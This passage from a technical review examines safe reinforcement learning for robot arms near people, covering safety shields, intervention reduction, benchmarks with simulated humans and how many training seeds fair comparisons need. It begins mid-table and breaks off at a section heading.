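| *SafeDojo* on real arms | 1,500 simulated episodes for each group of four tasks; 50 human demonstrations for each real task | Practice inside the video model |
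| ESPO on the reaching task (Gu and colleagues) | None | 5.7 million simulated steps |

Wendl and colleagues started all the methods from the same prior policy, which makes the comparison between them fair but doesn't show whether the whole process uses less experience than learning from scratch. In one of their simulated tests, the prior policy came from 2 million recorded steps. Suppose a robot then needs 200,000 more steps, while an ordinary method would need 1.5 million in total. For a single task, using the prior takes more experience, at 2.2 million steps. If ten similar tasks can share the recorded data, the average falls to 400,000 steps per task, well below the 1.5 million for the ordinary method.

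Adding up steps in this way counts unequal steps as equal. A simulated step takes very little computing time and can't injure anyone, while a real step adds wear to the robot and a demonstration takes up a person's time. A factory might accept 100 million simulated steps to avoid 10,000 real ones. Researchers could report simulated steps, real steps and demonstrations separately.

Engineering work is harder to count. The race car's simulator rests on known equations for how cars move, and a motion-capture system tracks the car. The SBSRL policy also receives a window of past measurements to deal with delays. For a robot that works beside people, someone would have to build a comparable model of how people move, and no such equations exist.

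Violations can also go uncounted if they happen while the training data is being collected. In its simulated tests, SBSRL learned from data collected by a possibly unsafe policy, but its violation count began only with online training. Half of the 1,500 simulated episodes in each *SafeDojo* training set contain a collision, for a total of 3,000 collision episodes across the four sets. These collisions were harmless in simulation, but if a robot had to gather the same data next to a person, most of the danger would come before the learning curve begins.

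## Does a safety shield slow learning around people?

A shield can prevent collisions from the first training step, without learning from accidents, because it combines a model of the robot's movements with a limit on how fast people can move. In the table task, Thumm and Althoff's shield slowed learning slightly when the targets were random, but when the person stood between the arm and its target, only the shielded arm learned the task. In experiments without people, shields also sped up learning more often than they slowed it. The main drawbacks are time lost to stopping, extra computation and the detailed knowledge that a shield requires.

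### How the arm always keeps a way to stop

The system that Thumm and Althoff used, now called SaRA shield, sits between the policy and the arm's motors. The policy picks a new intermediate posture every 200 milliseconds. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield runs a check:

1. It takes the next 4 milliseconds of the intended trajectory, which is the planned movement towards that posture.
2. It adds a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the arm to a complete stop along the same path.
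3. It calculates the space that the arm could pass through before it stops.
4. It calculates every place that the person's body could reach in the same time, moving at up to 2 metres per second in any direction.
5. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm makes the intended movement. If they do, the arm follows the failsafe trajectory from the last successful check.

The shield represents each arm link and body part as a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends that is slightly larger than the part itself. Testing whether capsules overlap is simple, so a check takes about half a millisecond on a laptop.

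The proof of safety is by induction. The arm starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. Whenever a check succeeds, the arm moves for 4 milliseconds and has a new verified way to stop; otherwise, it follows the last one verified. It therefore always has a safe way to stop, whatever the policy does, so an untrained network is as safe as a trained one. The person can still walk into the arm, but only after it has stopped.

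The arm brakes much harder on the failsafe trajectory than in normal use. From its top speed of 2 radians per second, a joint can stop in about 0.23 seconds, instead of the 1.1 seconds it needs under normal limits. A person's hand moving at 2 metres per second travels about 45 centimetres in the shorter time and 2.3 metres in the longer one, so hard braking lets the arm work much closer to the person.

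### Why the shield runs more often than the policy

If the shield ran only once per action, it would have to allow for 200 milliseconds of movement plus the time to stop, during which a hand could travel 85 centimetres. Checking every 4 milliseconds cuts that distance to 46 centimetres. These figures leave out measurement error, the size of the body and the arm's own movement. Frequent checks therefore let the arm keep moving in many situations where a check once per action would have stopped it.

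Having the policy act 250 times per second would bring little benefit, because it makes slower decisions, such as whether to go around the person. A 20-second episode would also have 5,000 steps instead of 100. Thumm and Althoff tried running the unshielded policy at 50 and 250 actions per second, but it didn't learn any better.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof holds only if people never move faster than the assumed limit. At 3 metres per second, a hand could travel 69 centimetres while the arm stops, which is 23 centimetres beyond the region the shield checked, so the arm might still be moving when it hit the hand. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the shield, which assumes that people approach the robot at no more than 1.6 metres per second. A lower limit means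 fewer unnecessary stops, but it also leaves more human movements outside the guarantee.

The sensors also have to locate the person to within a known error. If the shield allows for an error of 5 centimetres and the true error is 20, it checks the wrong region, and it can't account for a person the sensors miss. Delays matter too. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) presents a camera system for the shield that takes about 66 milliseconds to process each input, and a hand can travel 13 centimetres in that time.

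The camera system predicts how the person will move and replaces the worst-case region with a smaller one. The region's median volume was 7.6 times smaller than with the 2-metre-per-second rule. The guarantee becomes statistical, with an estimated upper limit of about one dangerous failure per million hours. However, the simulated person was in the arm's workspace for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk rises in proportion to this time, the limit for someone who works there constantly would be about one failure per 40,000 hours. The test also excluded movements faster than 2 metres per second, and the system has no backup hardware.

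The third assumption is that the arm moves as planned. The 2022 proof requires it to follow its trajectory exactly. If a heavy tool or a worn brake increases the stopping time from 0.23 to 0.30 seconds, a hand can travel about 15 centimetres further than the shield allowed for. The 2024 version tolerates deviations from the planned path, but someone still has to work out how large they can be.

### Training at the table with and without the shield

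When the person blocked the direct path to the target, the unshielded arm's collision rate fell to about 25% in the second half of training. The arm still didn't reach the target, so it seems to have learned to avoid the person without finding a way around.

Thumm and Althoff attribute the shielded arm's success to the prevention of collisions that end the episode. Their method of reusing data probably made such collisions especially harmful to learning. For each recorded step, the learner also stored four copies in which the target was replaced with a posture the arm reached later in the same episode. This technique, called hindsight experience replay, lets the arm learn from failed attempts, because every attempt succeeds at reaching some posture. If a collision ends the episode at step 10, the learner can choose only from postures reached before the collision. A shielded arm stops short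 of the person and can try another direction, so its episode may provide up to 100 steps of data, including some from the far side of the person.

The shield could help less with random targets, because about 80% of the unshielded arm's episodes had no dangerous collision. Thumm and Althoff don't explain why the shielded arm learned slightly more slowly. The shield may have made the results of actions less predictable, because the same choice of posture could produce a full movement or a sudden stop, depending on small differences in where the person was.

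The shielded and unshielded agents both reached a final success rate of about 65%, but this is weak evidence about which learned better, because the task may not have allowed a much higher rate. About 25% of the shielded agent's episodes ran out of time. Thumm and Althoff inspected the failures and found that the person had blocked the path to the target in most of them.

### Reducing the number of interventions

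A safety intervention prevents a collision, but sudden braking can be unpleasant for the person and hard on the robot, and the arm needs time to get moving again. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid interventions by changing risky actions before they began. Their method checks the whole action, followed by a stop. If the arm could meet the person at any point, one of two procedures changes the action:

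- Proactive replacement tries random actions until one passes the check. If none does, the robot takes a neutral action, such as standing still.
- Proactive projection looks for a safe target close to the original one, usually by shortening the movement. If the robot is already somewhere the person could reach, the new target is the nearest point outside that region.

The ordinary shield keeps running underneath, so a mistake in either procedure cannot cause a collision.

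The task was for an arm with six joints to reach a target near a simulated person. Training used PPO with the shield, with five seeds and a million steps per run. Without the new procedures, the shield intervened in up to 7.5% of steps at the beginning of training and 2.5% by the end. Either procedure cut the final rate to around 0.25%, which means one intervention instead of ten in a full 400-step episode. Replacement did not reduce the return, and projection reduced it only slightly.

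They also trained a shielded arm with PID-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty to keep cost within a budget. Even after extensive tuning, it failed to learn a policy that did the task well and needed few interventions. The cost was 1 for each step with an intervention and did not include collisions. All the arms had the shield, so PID-Lagrangian's failure meant poor performance or frequent braking, not injuries. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well PID-Lagrangian would prevent collisions without a shield.

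A fixed penalty for interventions was also hard to set. In a Safety Gym task where a robot presses buttons, a penalty of 0.01 made no difference. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot prioritized avoiding interventions above all else and performed much worse.

On four versions of Safety Gym tasks, with ten seeds each, projection again greatly reduced interventions. Replacement was less effective because random guesses often failed to produce a safe action. Projection also gave a higher return than PID-Lagrangian. The shield eliminated cost in the two versions where the robot drives to goals. In the two button-pressing versions, some cost remained because the shield did not cover wrong buttons. A button can change from right to wrong while the robot is touching it, so stopping is not always safe. PID-Lagrangian substantially reduced the number of wrong presses in these versions.

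The shield's perfect record in the goal tasks is not directly comparable with the results of ordinary constraint-based methods. Safety Gym's simulated distance sensor can miss an obstacle hidden behind another, so Thumm and colleagues gave the shield the exact position of every obstacle. The policy's safety therefore depended on information that the policy itself did not receive.

### Evidence from drones and grid worlds

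The most detailed measurements of a shield's effect on learning speed come from a simulated drone. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained the drone to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the area where it was allowed to fly. Their shield looked 20 steps ahead and changed each action as little as possible to keep the drone safe. It also selected safe starting positions for the training episodes.

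A drone trained with both the shield and safe starting positions needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200, out of a maximum of 250, than a drone trained with neither. It also reached 80% of its own final return ten times faster. When the researchers added penalties to both approaches and compared the fastest version of each, these advantages fell to 1.8 times and seven times. The shield accounts for only part of the speedup, because the safe starting positions also made learning much faster.

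These results also help explain why shields speed up learning. Preventing episodes from ending early matters, since unshielded drones failed to learn the task when a violation ended the episode. But this can't be the only benefit, because the shielded drone learned faster even when leaving the permitted area did not end the episode. The shield may also have made the drone's experience more useful by keeping it in the region where it needed to fly.

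A policy can become dependent on its shield. One drone that earned a return of 214 with the shield earned only 31 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the shield off. A larger training penalty for actions that the shield had to correct prevented this drop, and the drone trained that way earned about 211 with or without the shield. But every version still broke the safety limits when the shield was off.

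*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) tests a situation more like the one at the table, in which an agent has to cross a small grid while an opponent patrols it. The shield allows only moves that are safe even if the opponent responds in the worst possible way. Over five runs, the shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded ones never learned to avoid the opponent reliably. As with the arm, the shield helped most when danger lay between the learner and its goal.

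*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also reports faster learning with a shield, although the gain was smaller on the Goal task than on the Circle task. It proves that a sufficiently permissive shield does not lower the performance that training can eventually reach, but the proof does not cover learning speed. The SaRA shield may not always be permissive enough, because it stops the arm whenever a sudden movement by the person could cause a collision, even if the person is standing still.

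### When a shield blocks useful exploration

A shield that treats safe actions as dangerous can make the final policy worse. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) tested a shield that starts with no model of its surroundings and learns one during training. When an action leads to an accident, the shield also blocks actions that seem similar. The table shows average results over 30 runs for five of the seven tasks. Higher rewards are better, and the times include testing.

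| Task | Reward without shield | Reward with shield | Minutes without shield | Minutes with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding another robot on a grid | 0.37 | 0.07 | 3 | 76 |
| Staying on a pavement | 0.93 | 0.67 | 13 | 107 |
| Carrying taxi passengers on a grid | −148 | −93 | 6 | 10 |
| Driving around a blocked area | 28.8 | 29.8 | 14 | 168 |
| Racing a car | 376 | 622 | 128 | 209 |

The shielded policies earned more reward on three of these tasks, and slightly more on the two that the table leaves out. On the table's other two tasks, Waga and colleagues think the shield blocked actions the agent needed to explore. The worst result came from the task closest to working near a person, in which another robot moves at random. The comparison uses the best policy found within a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't show whether the shielded agents would have caught up with more training.

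SaRA shield is less likely to make this kind of mistake, because it calculates danger from distances and speeds instead of estimating it from past accidents. But it still blocks some harmless robot movements, because it accounts for the fastest movement the person could make in any direction.

### How much time the arm spends stopped

In a 2024 study, Thumm and colleagues measured how much stopping for safety slows a robot arm. They recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the robot was switched off. They then simulated an arm moving repeatedly between two points on the same table and measured how much of its planned movement it completed under different safety rules. The arm followed a fixed path and wasn't learning.

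| Safety rule | Share of movement completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 metres of the robot's base | 7% |
| Never move faster than 0.25 metres per second | 39% |
| Stop just before a person could reach the arm (the 2022 shield) | 59% |
| Slow down enough that any contact is harmless (the 2024 shield) | 93% |

In a test on a physical robot arm with a person working beside it, the 2022 rule allowed 56% of the movement and the 2024 rule allowed 94%.

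Stops also affect sample efficiency because each policy action takes a fixed amount of time, even when the arm is still. A movement that takes 20 steps without a shield would take about 34 at the 2022 shield's rate and about 22 at the 2024 shield's. An arm that often waits during training also gathers fewer steps in which its actions have any effect. A policy could learn to avoid some of these delays by staying further from the person, which the arm on a fixed path could not do.

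The gain in speed requires stronger assumptions. The 2024 shield limits the arm's kinetic energy at contact, for example to 0.49 joules for a blunt part touching a hand and 0.11 joules for one touching a face. For a sharp tool touching a hand, the limit is much lower if the arm could trap the hand against the table. The shield therefore needs data on the shape of the tool and the position of every surface the arm could trap someone against. It also relies on the assumption that people don't move into the arm in a way that makes the impact worse. The Human-Robot Gym suite has a simpler contact mode, which slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before it touches anyone.

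### Computing time and prior knowledge

The extra computation can be small for a robot arm. In the 2024 study, the rule that stops the arm before contact took 0.15 milliseconds per check, and the rule that allows safe contact took 0.41 milliseconds. The drone's shield needed far more computation because it solved an optimisation problem at every step. Training took about 12 milliseconds per step with the shield and 2.3 milliseconds without it. With the shield, the drone reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps but used about twice as much computing time. The extra computing time would matter less on a physical drone that acts 50 times a second, because each step lasts 20 milliseconds anyway.

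The prior knowledge a shield needs is harder to supply. The SaRA shield needs an accurate model of how the arm moves and brakes, and continuous measurements of the person's position. Pranger and Könighofer's tool needs a formal model of the environment that lists every possible state, which restricts it to small problems. They provide automatically generated models for their grid worlds, but a specialist has to write one for most other tasks.

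Learning the shield from experience avoids this work but doesn't guarantee safety while the agent explores. The shield that Waga and colleagues tested allows actions for which it has no data, because blocking them would prevent exploration. In the grid task with another robot, it reduced the average number of training episodes with an accident by only about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623.

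## What have benchmarks with simulated people measured?

Benchmarks with simulated people have measured how well robots learn collaborative tasks and how often trained policies hit someone. They have rarely measured both learning speed and collisions for the same learner, so there is little direct evidence on whether safety slows learning around people. The simulated people adapt very little to the robot.

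### Learning behind a shield

Human-Robot Gym has eight tasks. In two, the person and the robot only share a workspace while the arm reaches for a target or moves an object. In the other six, the robot works with the person by presenting an object for inspection, helping with lifting, hammering or stacking, handing over an object, or receiving one. The two handover tasks use power and force limiting, and all the others use speed and separation monitoring.

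Thumm and colleagues used motion capture to record human movements for each task, with the relevant objects in the scene. Each task has 8 to 15 recordings. The simulator picks one at random for each episode and slightly varies where the person starts and which way they face.

Recordings cause a problem when the person has to wait for the robot, as in a handover. A frozen person looks unnatural, and looping a short clip makes the body jump. The simulator instead drifts back and forth through the recording around t₀, the moment when the wait begins:

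replay time = t₀ + Σᵢ vᵢ × sin(ωᵢ × (t − t₀))

The amplitudes vᵢ and frequencies ωᵢ are random in each episode. With a single term and an amplitude of half a second, the person would move back and forth through the part of the recording between half a second before t₀ and half a second after it. The recording continues once the robot has done its part, such as delivering the object. The person does not otherwise respond to the robot.

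Thumm and colleagues tested six of the tasks with SAC and three variants that use a hand-written expert controller. One variant starts training episodes from states that the expert reached. The other two also reward the agent, one for staying close to the expert's states and the other for choosing actions similar to the expert's.

The agents learned to reach for targets and to pick and place objects. They had some success at lifting an object with the person and at handing one over, but none learned to take an object from the person or to stack objects together. Thumm and colleagues conclude that manipulation and human movement are the two main sources of difficulty. Manipulation may be the bigger obstacle, judging by their ratings of the two handover tasks. They rate the human movement as hard in both, but the manipulation as harder when the robot has to take the object, which the agents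 did not learn to do.

Expert knowledge helped when the robot was rewarded only for completing the task. In the pick-and-place task, rewarding actions similar to the expert's raised the success rate to nearly 100%, higher than the expert's own rate. Expert knowledge made no difference for reaching and lifting, where the robot already gets a reward for partial progress. Rewarding expert-like actions requires an expert that can suggest an action at every training step, and many manipulation tasks have no such expert.

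Every agent in these experiments had a shield, so the study compares how well the agents learned, not how often they broke a safety limit. For the same reason, it doesn't measure whether the shield sped up or slowed down learning.

With so few recordings, an agent might memorise the person's movements. Thumm and colleagues checked this on the lifting task, where the robot depends heavily on what the person does. They trained agents on seven recordings and tested them on the other two, using five splits and five seeds per split. Success and reward were only slightly lower on the unseen recordings. This is good evidence against memorisation, but all nine recordings show people doing the same job. Someone letting go of the load early would be a much harder test.

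Thumm and colleagues also ran a physical arm with the agents from their study of safety interventions. The shielded PPO agent consistently reached its targets, and the arm moved more smoothly with either method of changing risky actions in advance. They show this in a video but don't report success or collision rates for the physical arm.

### Success and collisions in policies that imitate

*HARP-Bench* reports both success and safety, but for policies that learn by imitation. Scripted controllers demonstrate each task, and the policies learn to copy them from camera images and written instructions. Because these policies don't explore during training, the relevant sample count is the number of demonstrations, which is 300 for each of the 37 tasks, or 11,100 in total. Most tasks take 5 to 15 seconds at 20 steps per second, so the demonstrations contain very roughly 1 to 3 million recorded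 steps.

The tasks cover four kinds of human activity:

- **Cueing** (7 tasks): the person's behaviour shows the robot what to do. For example, the person drinks from a cup and the robot should pour water.
- **Contribution** (10 tasks): the person does part of the job, such as putting one of two shoes in a box.
- **Interruption** (10 tasks): the person picks up an object that the robot needs, and the robot has to wait for it.
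- **Co-presence** (10 tasks): the person does unrelated work nearby.

The last three groups use the same ten underlying jobs, so the benchmark tests far fewer than 37 separate skills.

The person is an animated avatar whose actions start on a trigger. In interruption tasks, the trigger can depend on the position of the robot's gripper, so the avatar reaches for an object just as the robot is about to use it. In contribution tasks, the avatar starts at a random time early in the episode.

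The developers ran each policy for 100 evaluation episodes per task and counted any collision with the avatar as a failure. π0 and SmolVLA are pretrained models that turn images and instructions into movements, while ACT and Diffusion Policy are imitation learners without that pretraining. As reference points, the developers also tested two scripted experts that receive the exact position of every object. One of them, the full-state expert, also receives the person's current activity and the action the robot should take next.

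| Policy | Success | Episodes with a collision | Average closest distance | Time spent within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-state expert | 99% | 0% | 15.8 cm | 5.7% |
| Expert without information about the person's actions | 48% | 29.9% | 12.6 cm | 9.4% |
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm | 8.8% |
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm | 9.5% |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm | 9.3% |

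Among the learned policies, π0 succeeded most often, but ACT was best on all three safety measures. π0 had about twice as many successes and twice as many collisions as ACT, and both had roughly one collision per success. Successes and collisions did not rise together across all four policies, since Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA succeeded less often than ACT but collided more. With only four policies, which differ in design and pretraining, these results can't show that success around people requires collisions.

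The comparison between the two experts is cleaner because they use the same motion planner and grasps. The full-state expert, which has information about the person, succeeded twice as often as the other and had no collisions. Much of the conflict between success and safety in these tasks may therefore come from not knowing what the person is about to do. A real robot would have to infer this from its sensors, whereas the full-state expert is given it.

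The distance scores are harder to interpret than the collision rate. Some tasks, such as taking a kitchen knife from the person's hand, require the robot to come close, so a robot that did nothing could score better on distance than one that did the job safely. The developers also chose the 10-centimetre threshold themselves.

Another experiment tested how much harder the tasks are with a person present. The developers trained ACT separately for each task, using 300 demonstrations either with or without a person. The policies trained without people succeeded in 42% of episodes when nobody was there. Their success rate fell to 14% when a person did unrelated work nearby, 10% when the person helped and 5% when the person interrupted.

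Training with people raised these rates to 19%, 18% and 8%, and success without people hardly changed. The number of demonstrations was the same, so sample efficiency improved on tasks with people. The experiment didn't vary that number, so it doesn't show how many demonstrations a policy would need to reach a given level of success or safety.

The developers also took policies trained on simulated data and tested them on a physical arm that had to put objects in a bin, with 30 trials per condition. The policy trained without people succeeded in 40% of trials when working alone and 13% when a person helped. Training with a simulated helper raised the success rate with a person's help to 33% (10 successes instead of 4), but this difference could be due to chance. Neither type of training led to any successes when the person interrupted. The developers didn't measure the distance between the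 robot and the person precisely, so these trials are evidence about task success, not safety.

### When the person gets in the way

Interruptions were also the hardest part of a second benchmark. In *HRIBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 13 tasks in which the person is an instructor who shows the robot what to do, a collaborator who works with it, or an intruder who disrupts its work. They scored timing, the order of actions and safety as well as success. For each task, they adapted three existing robot policies on 50 simulated examples and tested them on 10 new ones.

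| Person's role | Success of GR00T N1.5 | Success of π0.5 | Success of ACT | Range of safety scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 53% | 53% | 43% | 0.98–0.99 |
| Collaborator | 50% | 46% | 37% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Intruder | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.72–0.74 |

All three policies often continued with their original plan after the intruder had changed the scene. The percentages are consistent with a total of 30 intruder episodes. If that is the total, each policy succeeded in only three, which is too few to rank the policies.

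GR00T N1.5 had the highest safety score in every role and was first or tied for first on success, so its results don't show the split seen between π0 and ACT. But the safety score covers recognising contradictory instructions and recovering from disruptions as well as avoiding collisions, so a more capable policy can score higher on safety without keeping any further from the person.

The two benchmarks also time their interruptions differently. Liu and colleagues fix the schedule of interruptions in advance so that every policy faces the same one. A slow policy may then be at an earlier stage of its task than a fast one when the intruder arrives. The gripper trigger in *HARP-Bench* avoids this problem, but it interrupts each policy at a different time.

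Liu and colleagues found that simulated examples could make up for a shortage of real ones when training a model to control a physical arm. After training on 20 real demonstrations for each of three tasks, GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. When it first trained on simulated versions of the tasks, it succeeded in 13. They did not test how many extra real demonstrations would have produced the same improvement, and they scored the trials only on success.

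### Contact on purpose

In the tasks above, contact usually means that something has gone wrong. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied picking up a small object, such as a screw, from a person's palm, where contact is hard to avoid. They trained a simulated arm with SAC and set a limit of 50 newtons on the force against the hand.

ContactRL puts safety in the reward instead of using a separate cost function. Reaching the hand earns 500 points, and the force term adds 2 × (50 − F) points for a contact force of F newtons. A touch of 10 newtons therefore earns 580 points in total, and a blow of 100 newtons earns 400. Each extra newton lowers the total by two points, so the reward favors gentler contact but adds no additional penalty for exceeding the force limit.

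Even so, the force term made a large difference. A policy trained only to reach the hand exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of simulated episodes. Adding the force term at half its final weight cut this to 13% without changing completion time. Doubling the weight without adding other terms made the arm too cautious. The final version, which also included terms for smooth movement and for smaller steps near the hand, exceeded 50 newtons in only 0.2% of episodes and was the fastest of the safe versions. On this task, a well-designed reward improved safety without slowing the finished policy.

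Mulkana and colleagues compared the final version with two constraint-based methods over 1,000 simulated episodes.

| Method | Success | Average time | Violations of the force limit | Reported violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87% | 0.50 s | 1 | 0.20% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 56% | 1.08 s | 1 | 0.20% |
| CPO | 33% | 0.35 s | 7 | 2.41% |

The reported rates don't match the counts (7 violations in 1,000 episodes would be 0.7%), so they probably use a different denominator. On either measure, ContactRL and SAC-Lagrangian were equally safe, and ContactRL succeeded much more often. But Mulkana and colleagues chose ContactRL's reward by comparing five versions, and a similar search might have helped the other methods. They compared finished policies, not the number of steps each method needed, so the results don't show which method learned fastest.

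The hardware trials are the best evidence on physical contact in these studies. Twelve people each held out five objects in two positions three times, for a total of 360 trials. The contact force stayed below 10 newtons in every trial and below 7 in 95% of them. The arm had a shield that capped its kinetic energy at 0.3 joules, which limits a moving mass of 0.93 kilograms to about 0.8 metres per second. Nobody tested the policy without the shield or ran the other methods on the physical arm, so the trials don't show how much of the safety came from learning.

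Participants were told to be cautious during the handovers, and some also helped the robot by adjusting their hands slightly so that it could complete the pickup. The simulated hand could not adjust in this way. In a separate accuracy test, the arm came within a centimetre of its target in only half of 30 attempts.

### Recorded, scripted and generated people

*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) distinguishes open-loop human models, in which the person's actions don't depend on the robot's, from interactive ones, in which the person adapts to the robot. Most of the simulated people in these studies are open-loop or close to it.

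*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple simulated person who reaches for random points and ignores the robot. The table compares this person with the others.

| Study | Form of the person | Source of movement | Response to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumm and colleagues (Human-Robot Gym) | Whole body | 8 to 15 recordings per task | Waits for the robot to finish its part |
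| *HARP-Bench* | Whole body, 46 appearances | Clips from motion-capture libraries, adjusted to the objects | Some actions start when the gripper reaches a certain place |
| Liu and colleagues | Whole body | A model that turns text into movement, followed by corrections | Disruptions follow a fixed schedule |
| Mulkana and colleagues | A flat plate weighing 0.5 kg | A random hand position in each episode | Physical contact only |
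| Kiemel and colleagues | Moving arms | Random target points for the hand | None |

*HARP-Bench* scripts its avatars so that every policy faces controlled, repeatable conditions. If the avatars adapted to the robot, they might act more carefully around a clumsy policy than around a skilful one, which would make the comparison less fair.

Simpler models of people also take less computation to simulate. Adding an animated avatar to a *HARP-Bench* scene cuts rendering speed from 203 to 90 frames per second. Mulkana and colleagues used a flat plate because a whole body would have slowed the simulation and complicated training. *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation* (2025) uses an even simpler model, in which a cylinder and a sphere represent the hand, and the arm moves to positions drawn from a normal distribution.

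A simulated person who doesn't adapt to the robot can make a task too hard or too easy. In the 2022 table task, the shielded arm often ran out of time because the person was standing in its way, when a real colleague might have moved aside. The task can also be too easy, because real people may reach for something the robot has just moved, or start taking risks once they trust the robot. Fixed recordings contain none of these reactions, so a policy can't learn to deal with them.

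The 46 avatars in *HARP-Bench* mainly test whether a policy can cope with people who look different. They don't show how it would behave around people whose bodies or behaviour differ, such as someone who moves unusually slowly or has a tremor. Generating movements by computer could add variety with little effort, but the results need careful checking. Only 786 of the 2,000 interactions that Liu and colleagues generated passed their checks for problems such as unreachable positions and bodies that overlapped with objects.

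*Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) reports that robots trained to take objects from synthetic hands with generated movements performed as well as robots trained on high-quality recordings. Because the method needs no recordings, it can cover many more objects and hand movements.

Some recent work also gives the person a more realistic body. In *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026), the partner has a physical body that follows a reference movement. A push from the robot produces a force in return, which lets the training reward favour gentle contact.

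Clothing is harder to simulate, because current simulators don't model the forces from garments realistically. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) therefore trains a dressing robot on many simulated body shapes but leaves force out of the simulation. The robot learns about force later, on hardware, and the final test covers 264 dressing trials with 12 people.

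### Direct evidence on the trade-off

Kiemel and colleagues come closest to measuring a trade-off between performance and collisions with a simulated person. They first trained a backup policy to dodge obstacles, then trained a second network to reach for targets. The backup took over whenever the estimated risk of a collision was above a threshold, so lowering the threshold made it take over more often.

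The table compares two ways of estimating risk for a robot beside the simulated person. One uses the robot's current situation and intended action, and the other uses a forecast of the next situation. The last column is the number of targets per second multiplied by the average time to a collision.

| Risk estimate | Actions replaced at the start of training | Targets per second | Average time to a collision | Targets per collision |
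|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current situation and action | 6.5% | 0.79 | 96 s | 76 |
| Current situation and action | 7.5% | 0.49 | 191 s | 94 |
| Forecast | 6.5% | 0.70 | 114 s | 80 |
| Forecast | 7.5% | 0.63 | 139 s | 88 |

With the first estimate, the stricter threshold doubled the time to a collision but cut the rate of reaching targets by 38%. Much of the gain came from the arm getting less done, since targets reached per collision rose by only about a quarter. With the forecast, the stricter threshold had a smaller effect on both speed and safety. Even the safest version had a collision about every three minutes.

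The trade-off also depends on the task. When the arm had to drop balls into moving hoops near the same simulated person, the trained policy scored more than once a second and went more than 20,000 seconds on average before a collision. This task may give the arm more freedom to stay away from the person's hands. Both experiments measured policies after training, so they show how much safety reduces performance but not how many training steps it adds.

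A similar experiment without simulated people suggests that this trade-off is partly avoidable. In *SAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated robots to carry a load together through gates and corridors. A safety filter cut the number of steps with a collision from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, but success fell from 67.3% to 59.3% and the robots dropped the load more than twice as often. They then changed the training so that the robots learned to propose safer actions and coordinate better. With the same filter, success rose to 71.0% and steps with a collision fell to 0.5 per thousand. A person replaced one of the robots only in the hardware trials, which did not test the robots without the filter.

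The 2022 table task is still the most direct evidence on learning speed, but it covered only one robot and one learning algorithm, and it used a shield rather than a cost budget for safety.

The evidence on cost budgets is even weaker. The test of PID-Lagrangian with replayed human motion set a limit on shield interventions, not on collisions. Mulkana and colleagues measured contact force for constraint-based methods, but only after training. None of these studies shows how quickly a robot learns under different limits on collisions with a person.

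Human-Robot Gym already has most of what such an experiment needs. Its shield is optional, it records dangerous contact separately from safe contact, and a million training steps take about five hours on ten processor cores. Researchers could train SAC separately with no safety measure, with a cost budget, and with the shield. Ten million-step runs of each would take about six days on those ten cores.

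## How many random seeds does a fair comparison need?

Many studies in this field train each method with five seeds or fewer. Five seeds are enough to detect only very large differences, about twice the typical spread between seeds. Detecting a difference as large as the spread takes about 16 seeds per method. Safety comparisons may require more, because a few dangerous runs can matter more than the average. If one training run in ten produces an unsafe policy, a researcher needs 29 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

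### Early warnings

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran the same algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. All the papers they reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some averaged only their best runs.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) showed in *How Many Random Seeds?* that a statistical test can still find a significant difference between algorithms that perform equally well. They compared two such algorithms on a simulated running robot, with five seeds each. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large between equally good methods, was 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Even when the test works correctly, this threshold allows a false alarm in one out of 20 comparisons between equal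 methods.

Later work looked at which statistics to use. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) compares statistical tests by how often they report a difference that doesn't exist and how often they detect a real one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends reporting intervals instead of single averages. It also recommends the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. This mean is reasonable for reward but can be misleading for cost, because it leaves out the highest costs.

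### What 20 seeds revealed in CRAX

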